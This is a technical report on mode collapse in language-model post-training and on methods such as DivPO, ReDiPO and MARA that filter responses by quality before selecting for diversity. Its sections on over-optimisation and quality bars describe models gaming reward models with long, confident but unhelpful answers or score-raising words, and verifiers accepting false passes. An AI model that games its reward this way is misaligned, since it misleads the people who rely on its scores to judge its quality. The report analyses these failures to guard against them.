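# Selecting varied responses above a quality bar in language-model training

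## Why training narrows a model's answers, and the idea of filtering before diversifying

Selecting varied responses above a quality bar is a family of methods for training a language model to give good answers without giving the same few every time. Ordinary training tends to make a model put most of its probability on a few answers when many others would be equally good, which researchers call mode collapse. For example, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues observed in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) that users who repeatedly ask a chat model for a story under one title get stories with much the same characters, events and style. Mode collapse does little harm when someone wants a single fact, but it does more in fiction, brainstorming, generating synthetic training data, and sampling many attempts at a hard problem to keep the best.

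### The parts of post-training

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or instruct model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how the two kinds of model respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the name, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow, and both need a way to tell better responses from worse ones.

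The quality judgment often comes from a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Developers train it on preference pairs, each containing a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, until the gap between two scores predicts which response people prefer. In the standard formulation, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use a verifier, a program or model that marks a response as passing or failing, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests.

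Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The loss can therefore fall even when both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more.

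Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt several times. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass a verifier and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. With the division, the passing answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failing ones about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

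### What maximising reward leaves undecided

Suppose several answers to a prompt all earn the same top reward. The model's expected reward is the sum, over all answers, of probability times reward, so it doesn't matter how the model divides its probability among the top answers. An even spread is optimal, but as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, so is putting all the probability on one answer. The objective therefore favors neither keeping nor dropping the other good answers.

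In practice the course of training breaks the tie, and it tends to break it towards whichever answer is already ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the following for an idealised learner that climbs the expected reward smoothly and treats each complete answer as one option:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

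Here pᵢ is the current probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have reward 1 and probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers with reward 0 share the remaining 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. But the update is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the more common answer and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the rarer one. This widens the gap between their probabilities, and the more common answer's higher probability then leads to a still larger update.

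Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is slightly too strong when answers tie exactly. If every answer the model gives earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model's probabilities don't change. Probability drifts between equally rewarded answers only when the model also gives worse ones, and the drift slows as training makes those rarer. Still, the effect appears in experiments. On a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on a single region, even though the training included a bonus for spreading out.

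Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the reference model. The training objective becomes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's; β sets how heavily that movement counts. This objective has a known optimum:

π* ∝ π_ref · exp(R/β)

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

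GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this formula, and a small example shows both. Let the reference model give three good answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set β = 0.05. (For simplicity these are the only answers.)

| Answer | Reference model | All rewards equal | C leads by 0.1 | A leads by 0.1 |
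|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

With equal rewards, every answer gets the same multiplier, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The ratios stay at 6 : 3 : 1 whatever β is. So the penalty preserves the reference model's imbalance, and weakening the penalty does not make the rare answer more likely.

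When rewards are unequal, the exponential magnifies the difference. At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against an equally likely rival by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. That is enough to lift C from last place to first, or to give A nearly all the probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same lead multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two responses identical scores, and a difference of 0.1 may be only noise, but at this β the optimal policy would still choose the higher-scoring response almost every time.

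The formula describes the end point of perfect training, where equally good answers keep their probability ratios from the reference model, while the feedback equation describes how training gets there. The penalty pulls the ratios back towards the reference model's, but only weakly when β is small, and Sinha and colleagues regard it as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Neither analysis gives reason to expect equally good answers to become equally likely unless someone changes the rewards or the training data. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards, adjusting those above a bar so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

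### Where in training the variety disappears

Much of the loss of variety happens before the stage of training that optimises a reward, although the algebra suggests it would happen during that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the openly released Olmo 3 family through its training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), using 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 tasks, from summarisation and code to fiction and contested questions of value. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured variety in four ways: the range of wording, the distance between outputs in meaning, the logical disagreement between them, and an "effective number" of dissimilar outputs.

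Olmo 3 suits the question because its developers released parallel versions trained from one base model. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

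| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

Both full pipelines lost most of their variety while learning to imitate examples, before any training on preference pairs or rewards. DPO sharply reduced variety only where some still remained. In that case, the effective number of dissimilar outputs fell from about 3.4 per 16 samples to about 1.8. Turning off the Think models' written reasoning when they answered did not restore the variety, so the loss is in the trained weights, not the answer format.

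Reinforcement learning accounts for little of the lost diversity in these averages, but on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the reinforcement-learning stage of Instruct alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of those problems, while Think solved 93%. The comparison covers one model family at one size, and Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of teachers, so it cannot prove that narrow data caused the early drop.

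Some of the variety a model loses in training is variety among wrong answers, and losing that is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring diversity among correct outputs alone on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among correct outputs, and on the mathematics tasks 57% to 64% did. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, under 10% remained, so nearly all the narrowing there came from removing errors. A remedy for mode collapse should therefore restore variety among good answers without bringing back errors. A method that only raises total diversity can bring back errors without restoring variety among good answers.

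The trade between quality and variety is starkest in fiction, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The effective number of stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models, yet a judging model preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads one story at a time may never notice that the set has become more uniform.

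A much larger study found the same pattern in poetry. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026), Matthews and Hamilton collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight instruct models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of each model's poems. Models in the Ministral family opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most-used 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with about 12% in a collection of published human poems. However, the human collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the study included no base models for comparison, so its results can't show which stage of training caused the repetition.

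It did find that variety remained. Even the model with the smallest repertoire rhymed nearly 3,800 different words somewhere in its output. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they have a long tail of rhymes that they seldom use. A method that picks out rare good answers and trains on them could draw on that tail.

### Filtering first, then choosing for difference

Selecting rare answers is risky because training strongly optimises whatever score it is given. Reward exploitation means raising a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In the typical case, which Lambert calls over-optimisation, the reward model's score rises throughout training while the real quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised model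 scores highly on new prompts too, but its scores no longer reflect the quality of its responses. It may have learned to write long, confident but unhelpful answers, or to repeat rare words that raise the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and training a second, imperfect one on its labels. As they optimised against the imperfect model, the fixed model's score followed a regular curve whose shape depended on the optimisation method and the imperfect model's size. Verifiers can also accept a bad response, which is called a false pass. For example, a verifier that checks only the final number will accept a solution that reached it through a faulty argument.

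Suppose a developer adds a novelty bonus to the reward. A response with quality 0.2 and novelty 0.9 totals 1.1 and beats a response with quality 0.8 and novelty 0.2, which totals 1.0. Novel nonsense is easy to produce, so a model can quickly raise its reward by writing it.

The remedy in this report filters responses for quality before selecting among them for diversity. The developer samples a candidate pool, a set of responses to one prompt, and discards every response below a quality bar, such as a minimum reward-model score or a pass from a verifier. A diversity criterion, a rule that scores how different each response is from the others in the pool, then ranks the remaining responses, and the model trains on those selected. Rejection sampling, an older technique that Lambert describes, also samples and scores responses, but it fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones rather than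 choosing the most different of those that are good enough. The best-known version of the remedy, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), builds preference pairs in which the rarest good response is preferred to the most common poor one.

In the worked example above, once two responses have cleared the bar, a reward lead of 0.1 no longer determines which one the model learns from, so the factor of 7.4 no longer applies. Ranking the remaining responses by how much they differ then favours answer C, whose probability would have stayed at 0.1 under equal rewards. However, the developer can only select from responses the model produces. An answer with probability 0.1 appears at least once in a pool of 16 about 81% of the time, but one with probability 0.001 does so less than 2% of the time.

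The nonsense response with quality 0.2 is now excluded, provided the bar catches it. If it passes by mistake, the ranking will probably put it first, because it resembles nothing else in the pool. The diversity criterion can also fail among good responses. When Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the base model and the finished Think model, the score for range of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Ranking by wording would have made a collapsed model look diverse. A diversity criterion is a proxy, like a reward model, and selection puts the same optimization pressure on it. It is therefore unclear whether choosing for difference above a bar prevents mode collapse or gives the model a second score to exploit.

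## Setting the quality bar

A quality bar can be a pass/fail check, a fixed score, or a score that depends on the other responses in the pool. Pass/fail checks are the simplest. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model to invent a character and return the character's first name, city of birth and occupation as JSON. A response earned 1 if it was a valid JSON object with all three attributes and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cleared this bar 45.5% of the time before training.

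All valid responses score 1, so the researchers used diversity to pick both the chosen and the rejected response from among them. These pairs don't train the model to produce valid JSON, so to keep quality from slipping, the researchers added pairs with a random valid response as the chosen one and a random invalid response as the rejected one.

### Bars built on a reward score

Stories and advice have no such check, so the developer needs a cut-off on a reward model's score. A fixed cut-off is hard to choose because training on preference pairs determines the gaps between scores for one prompt but not their overall level. A score of 0.15 may therefore mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a constant cut-off when the range of rewards is known, and otherwise an upper percentile of the scores in each training batch.

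DivPO sets its bar relative to the best response in each pool. If R_max and R_min are the pool's highest and lowest scores, the two sets are:

chosen set: R ≥ R_max − ρ(R_max − R_min)

rejected set: R ≤ R_min + ρ(R_max − R_min)

The parameter ρ ranges from 0 to 0.5. At 0, only the best and worst responses remain, which gives the usual DPO pair. At 0.5, every response falls into one of the sets.

Suppose eight responses score 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. The range is 0.10, so ρ = 0.3 gives a margin of 0.03. The first four responses score at least 0.17 and form the chosen set. The last three score at most 0.13 and form the rejected set, which leaves the response at 0.14 in neither set.

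ρ is a fraction of the score range, not of the number of responses. Here ρ = 0.3 puts half the pool in the chosen set, but a single outlier can greatly change that share. If the best response scored 0.40 instead of 0.20, the bar would rise to 0.31 and only that response would clear it. The responses at 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 would move to the rejected set, leaving only one candidate for the diversity criterion. If instead the worst response scored −0.30, the bar would fall to 0.05 and all seven others would pass.

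*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) bases the quality bar on an instruct model's average score. Its method, ReDiPO, pools the instruct model's responses with responses from its base model that the instruct model has rewritten in its own style. For each prompt, the bar is (1 − δ)μ, where μ is the mean score of the instruct model's responses and δ is 0.15. If the mean is 10, the bar is 8.5, so an unusual response can be kept even if it scores somewhat below the instruct model's average.

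When the mean is negative, the formula puts the bar above the mean, so a tolerance meant to loosen the bar tightens it. For example, if μ is −10, the bar is −8.5. This could happen with the reward model that Samuel and colleagues use, because its score is unbounded. They do caution that δ makes sense only relative to the scores' actual distribution.

The table applies four bars to the pool of eight responses, treating all eight as the instruct model's. The last column applies the same bars after subtracting 0.30 from every score, which leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

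| Bar | Cut-off | Number passing | Number passing after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.15 | 0.15 | 4 | 0 |
| Top quarter of the pool | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 0.17 | 4 | 4 |
| ReDiPO, δ = 0.15 | 0.129 | 5 | 3 |

A developer could avoid the problem by setting the bar a certain number of standard deviations below the mean. It is unclear how often the problem arises. A related reward model gave GX-Chen and colleagues' starting model an average score of 10.9 on ordinary chat prompts, which suggests that most means are positive. Any prompts with negative means would be the ones the instruct model handles worst. ReDiPO drops any prompt with fewer than ten surviving responses, or fewer than two that began with the base model, so an accidentally strict bar could remove some of those prompts from training.

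### What the bar does to reward exploitation

Once a response clears the bar, a higher score doesn't improve its chance of selection. In the pool of eight, the response scoring 0.20 has no advantage over the one scoring 0.17 when DivPO picks from the chosen set. If it gained the extra 0.03 by padding the answer with confident phrases, that gain doesn't help it get selected. This matters because scores are least trustworthy at their extremes. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory, whose output usually correlates with its usefulness to the owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably quite bad for the owner.

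Even with a quality bar, DivPO still trains the model toward higher reward-model scores, because it takes each pair's chosen response from the top of the score range and its rejected response from the bottom. ReDiPO reduces this effect by pairing only responses with similar scores.

A quality bar also lets bad responses pass if the reward model scores them too highly. Lanchantin and colleagues asked for exactly five keywords for a story, but their reward model, ArmoRM, did not penalise answers that broke the five-word rule, so they set those answers' scores to 0 by hand during evaluation. No value of ρ would have caught the error, because ρ only moves the cut-off on ArmoRM's scale, but a separate word count would have. ReDiPO combines checks by using another language model to screen responses for safety before applying the reward bar. Combining checks helps only when they fail on different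 responses, and any bad responses that still pass then enter a diversity ranking that tends to favour odd responses.

Relative and fixed bars also behave differently when a developer trains in repeated rounds, sampling a fresh pool from the updated model each time. Suppose scores in the first pool run from 0.10 to 0.20, and scores in the next run from 0.20 to 0.30. At ρ = 0.3, the relative bar rises from 0.17 to 0.27. A response scoring 0.20 would be the best in the first pool but the worst in the second, where DivPO may use it as the rejected example. If the model has found a trick that raises the score, responses increasingly need it to clear the bar with each round. With a fixed bar of 0.17, the whole second pool would pass, and further gains in score would stop mattering.

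Percentile bars rise in the same way. ReDiPO's bar would also rise if a developer recomputed μ from each newly trained model, but not if μ always came from the original instruct model. Lanchantin and colleagues' results for online training, in which the model generates new training data as it learns, come from the character task. That task's pass/fail bar cannot rise, so the results don't show how DivPO's relative bar behaves over many rounds.

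### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a similar way of limiting optimisation and proved a bound on the harm. Her quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), presents this as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of seeking the best one.

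Because a quantilizer chooses at random, it never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Any harm the utility function leaves out is therefore, in expectation, at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause, which is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. A later forum post, *when to use quantilization*, separates the explicit utility that ranks the actions from the implicit loss that the bound limits.

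Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's responses is a serious false pass, and these false passes get the highest scores. Choosing at random from the top tenth selects one at most 1% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples selects one 63% of the time, because that is how often the samples include at least one.

Selection for diversity loses the quantilizer's guarantee because it replaces the random choice with another ranking. If the false passes are also the most unusual responses, then choosing the rarest response in the top tenth of 1,000 samples again produces one 63% of the time. Under any selection rule, though, picking one response from a pool of n produces a false pass at most n times as often as the model does. With 16 samples, this weaker bound limits the rate in this example to 1.6%. Smaller pools are therefore safer, but they contain fewer rare good answers.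 The bound applies only to the responses selected for training, and the trained model may produce false passes more often than its training data did.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem for language models too. If each round's output becomes the next round's base distribution, taking the top tenth twice amounts to taking the top hundredth of the original, and the bound grows from ten to a hundred.

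### Novelty search with a minimal criterion

Filtering for adequacy and then selecting for difference comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs breed and mutate a population of candidate solutions. Most such programs breed the candidates that score best on a goal. Novelty search ignores the goal and breeds candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already found. This avoids dead ends that look promising, but where many behaviours are possible, the search can spend much of its effort on useless ones.

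*Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which looks for novelty only among candidates that meet a basic requirement. Lehman and Stanley argued that natural evolution works this way. Every successful organism has to survive and reproduce, and evolution discovers many ways of doing so without ranking them on one scale. The requirement need not resemble biological survival. In Chromaria, a simulated world described in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016), a creature has offspring if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own.

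The minimal criterion corresponds to a pass/fail verifier, and both leave nothing to select when no candidate passes. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, a pool of 16 responses has no correct answer to learn from about 72% of the time. DivPO's relative bar always leaves at least one response, because the best in the pool passes by definition, but if all 16 are wrong, any response that passes is also wrong.

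### Adjusting rewards above the bar

All these methods use the bar to choose among sampled responses. In mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), GX-Chen and colleagues instead use it to change the reward, so that the optimal policy under KL-regularised training gives every passing answer the same probability.

The derivation starts from the optimum given earlier, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(R/β). Two answers y₁ and y₂ are equally likely there when π_ref(y₁) · exp(R(y₁)/β) equals π_ref(y₂) · exp(R(y₂)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

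R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

The answer that is rarer under the reference model needs a higher reward, by β times the difference in log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition on a simulated problem with two good regions, one with reward 0.75 and a less likely one with reward 1. The formula predicts that the preferred region will switch when β is about 0.132. In their runs, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

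MARA makes the condition hold for every answer above a bar τ. It picks as an anchor, z, the passing answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Rewards below τ stay as they are, and every passing answer y gets a new reward:

R̄(y) = R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Substituting R̄ into the optimum cancels π_ref(y). What remains is π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β), which is the same for every passing answer.

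The three answers from the earlier example show the size of the change when β = 0.05, C leads by 0.1, and all three clear the bar.

| Answer | Reference probability | Original reward | Optimum | Adjusted reward | New optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.935 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.990 | 0.33 |

C's reward falls slightly because its original lead was larger than needed to offset its rarity. MARA needs only the reference model's probabilities, not a separate measure of diversity.

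MARA's training updates are the same as those from the standard KL penalty if each passing answer is given the anchor's reward and treated as equally likely as the anchor under the reference model. In effect, MARA relaxes the penalty for good answers and keeps it for bad ones. A common alternative is to relax it for all answers. *SAGE* (2026) notes in its review of such methods that they can widen the range of answers but often destabilise training, leading to reward exploitation or lower accuracy on a single attempt. Sinha and colleagues use no bar and instead divide each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes an answer's share of the probability proportional to its reward. An answer with half the reward of the best one then appears half as often, whereas a bar can exclude it.

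MARA's optimum is more exposed to false passes than a quantilizer is. Suppose ten good answers and 90 false passes clear the bar, and the false passes hold only 1% of the reference model's total probability on passing answers. A quantilizer that samples passing answers in proportion to their reference probability would return a false pass 1% of the time, while MARA's optimum, which gives every passing answer equal probability, would return one 90% of the time. Training may stop well short of this optimum because the model rarely samples the false passes, but the adjusted reward is still highest for the passing answers with the lowest reference probability.

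GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned full reward if it was in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and followed the format just as well. With equal rewards, the optimum never favours the number that the starting model picked less often, yet some of the ordinary runs seem to have settled on 2, so the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe probably contributed too.

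MARA was also tested in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. It was compared with REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method, and each run was limited to 10,000 reward evaluations. On the harder of two tasks and at the stricter reward threshold, MARA found an average of 1,235 distinct high-scoring molecules, against 1,098 for REINVENT. MARA led on both tasks and at both thresholds in the main results, but the lead depends on a tuning parameter called sigma. At the next setting, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. The wider structural variety of the molecules hardly changed.

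The chat experiment is the closest to ordinary post-training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real user prompts and set the bar at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. They tested the model on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers, using a second reward model not used in training. The distinct count is the number of meaningfully different answers in ten samples. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. Forward KL measures divergence from the reference model in the opposite direction to the standard reverse KL.

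| Model | Training reward | Second model's reward | Distinct count | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the training reward and higher on a second reward not used in training, as we would expect if a bar reduces over-optimisation. But the standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the distinct count, so only the forward-KL version clearly differs from RLOO, and the derivation above applies to reverse KL.

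No version restored the distance in meaning between responses that the model had before training, and the reverse-KL version had the lowest. MARA evens out the probabilities of individual strings of text, so ten rewordings of one idea count as ten answers.

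## Measuring how different one response is from the others

A developer who wants different ideas, not just rewordings of one idea, needs a diversity criterion that can distinguish the two. Some criteria score how rare a response is under the model, which requires no comparison with other responses. Others score how far a response is from the rest of its pool, so the score changes when the pool changes. A third kind scores the spread of a whole set, so a single response counts only for the spread it adds.

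### Rarity under the model

The simplest criterion that Lanchantin and colleagues used in DivPO is the response's negative log-probability:

D(y) = −log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A response with probability 0.01 scores 4.6, and one with probability 0.0005 scores 7.6. The score requires almost no extra computation if the software saves token probabilities during sampling. Otherwise it requires one more pass through the model.

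The wording of a response can be rare even when its idea is common. Suppose a model tells the same joke half the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording has probability 0.0005 and a rarity score (negative natural log of probability) of 7.6. A second joke, which the model tells 1% of the time and always words the same way, scores only 4.6. Ranking by rarity would select the overused joke. The problem is smaller for short answers with few possible wordings, such as a city or a first name.

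*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested another measure on a collection of texts with human diversity labels, where something similar happens. Some of the low-diversity sets consist of paraphrases of one dramatic ending. A base model gives those endings a lower probability than typical endings from the varied sets, so scoring by rarity alone would favour the repetitive sets.

### Shared words and phrases

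Lanchantin and colleagues also used inverse word frequency, which scores a response higher when its words are uncommon in the pool. In the character task, they picked one attribute at random, such as occupation, and counted how often each value appeared among the valid responses. Counting words works well there because two characters described with the same occupation are alike in that respect.

For longer text, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested a measure based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

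D(yᵢ) = (distinct n-grams that appear only in yᵢ) / (all n-grams in yᵢ)

A related measure, Distinct-n, scores a whole set by dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number. Both measures require only counting, so they take very little compute, but neither distinguishes a new plot from an old plot in new words. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that n-gram scores approached their ceiling at level 2 or 3 of a language-model judge's five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising through all five. N-grams can therefore identify near-copies, but they are little help in finding which of several differently worded responses is the most different.

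### How length distorts the score

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If every token has probability 0.5, the negative log-probability is about 35 for a 50-token response and 69 for a 100-token response. Without a correction, ranking by rarity therefore tends to select long responses. Lanchantin and colleagues normalised for length when they used this criterion in the character task.

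Common lexical measures favour short responses instead. The type–token ratio, for example, divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words, and it falls as common words recur. Distinct-n has the same bias. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses an adjusted version:

EAD-n = (different n-grams) / (V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^N])

N is the total number of n-grams, and V is the vocabulary size raised to the power n. The denominator is the number of different n-grams that N random draws would produce on average. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens of text, the denominator is about 4,904 for single tokens, so the adjustment raises the score by only 2%. For longer n-grams, the adjustment changes almost nothing. Real text repeats n-grams far more than random draws do, so most of the length bias remains.

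In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) showed how strongly this bias can affect training data. They ran DivPO on short stories, using entropy (how unpredictable a response's tokens are) as the diversity criterion. In their data, both entropy and the ArmoRM quality score fell as stories got longer. DivPO's chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than its rejected ones.

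Their alternative, Diverse-NS, asks a model for a story containing three given words, then asks it to rewrite the story with a new plot, characters and opening at the same length. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one, provided that the rewrite:

- scores at least the median quality of all the originals
- has higher quality and higher entropy than its own original
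- differs from it in length by no more than five words.

Deshpande and colleagues started with 200,000 candidate pairs per model, kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in entropy, and trained on them with DPO. The table compares the results with those of DivPO trained on the same number of pairs. The middle columns give the percentage of different values in 100 generated characters.

| Model and training | First names | Cities | Occupations | Story quality | Words per story |
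|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 65 | 33 | 41 | 0.145 | 123 |
| with DivPO | 61 | 31 | 39 | 0.150 | 111 |
| with Diverse-NS | 69 | 42 | 49 | 0.141 | 139 |
| Olmo 2 7B, before | 33 | 31 | 52 | 0.144 | 74 |
| with DivPO | 33 | 30 | 55 | 0.144 | 62 |
| with Diverse-NS | 34 | 27 | 61 | 0.146 | 84 |

All the training data were stories, so the character columns test whether variety carries over to another task. Diverse-NS gave more varied occupations on both models but more varied cities only on Llama. With 100 characters per model, gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

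Matching lengths within each pair did not stop the trained models' stories from changing length. Diverse-NS made them 10 to 16 words longer, perhaps because long pairs were over-represented in the training data. DivPO made them 11 to 12 words shorter. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also ranked each story's score against other stories with the same word count, a measure they call Diversity Decile. With this correction, Diverse-NS still beat DivPO on the lexical measures on Olmo 2 7B. But Diversity Decile scores each story separately, so a model could do well on it by repeating one richly worded story.

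### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, and it can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a criterion that averages a response's distance from the rest of its group:

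D(yᵢ) = average over j ≠ i of [1 − cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)]

*ExTra* (2026) uses only the distance to the nearest neighbour:

D(yᵢ) = 1 − (highest cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) over j ≠ i)

*ExTra* gives this score only to correct responses. It also compares each response with a memory of earlier ones, so a repeated answer scores low.

Both criteria take one pass of the embedding model per response and a little arithmetic, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose a pool contains six versions of a common idea and two versions of a rare one. Versions of the same idea have similarity 0.99, and different ideas have similarity 0. The mean distance is 0.86 for each rare response and 0.29 for each common one, so the mean correctly favours the rare idea. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.01 for all eight because every response has a near-copy, so a good rare answer loses its advantage under that criterion as soon as it appears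 twice.

### Measuring the spread of a whole set

Mean distance works less well as a measure of a whole set, because a set can score highly by splitting into a few tight groups that lie far apart. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, used a determinant instead. Their method, DQO, builds a matrix L whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity between responses i and j:

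Div(y₁, …, y_k) = det(L), where Lᵢⱼ = cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embedding vectors. For two responses, it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings, so it is 1 when the embeddings are at right angles and 0 when they are identical. In a larger set, it approaches zero if any embedding nearly matches another or a weighted combination of several others.

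The table compares two sets of four responses. The first contains two pairs, with similarity 0.99 within each pair and 0 between responses from different pairs. In the second, any two responses have similarity 0.4.

| Measure | Two tight clusters | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance over all pairs | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| det(L) | 0.0004 | 0.48 |
| log det(L + I) | 2.21 | 2.57 |

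The clusters score higher on mean distance, although they contain only two ideas. Their determinant is (1 − 0.99²)², or about 0.0004, roughly 1,200 times smaller than that of the even spread.

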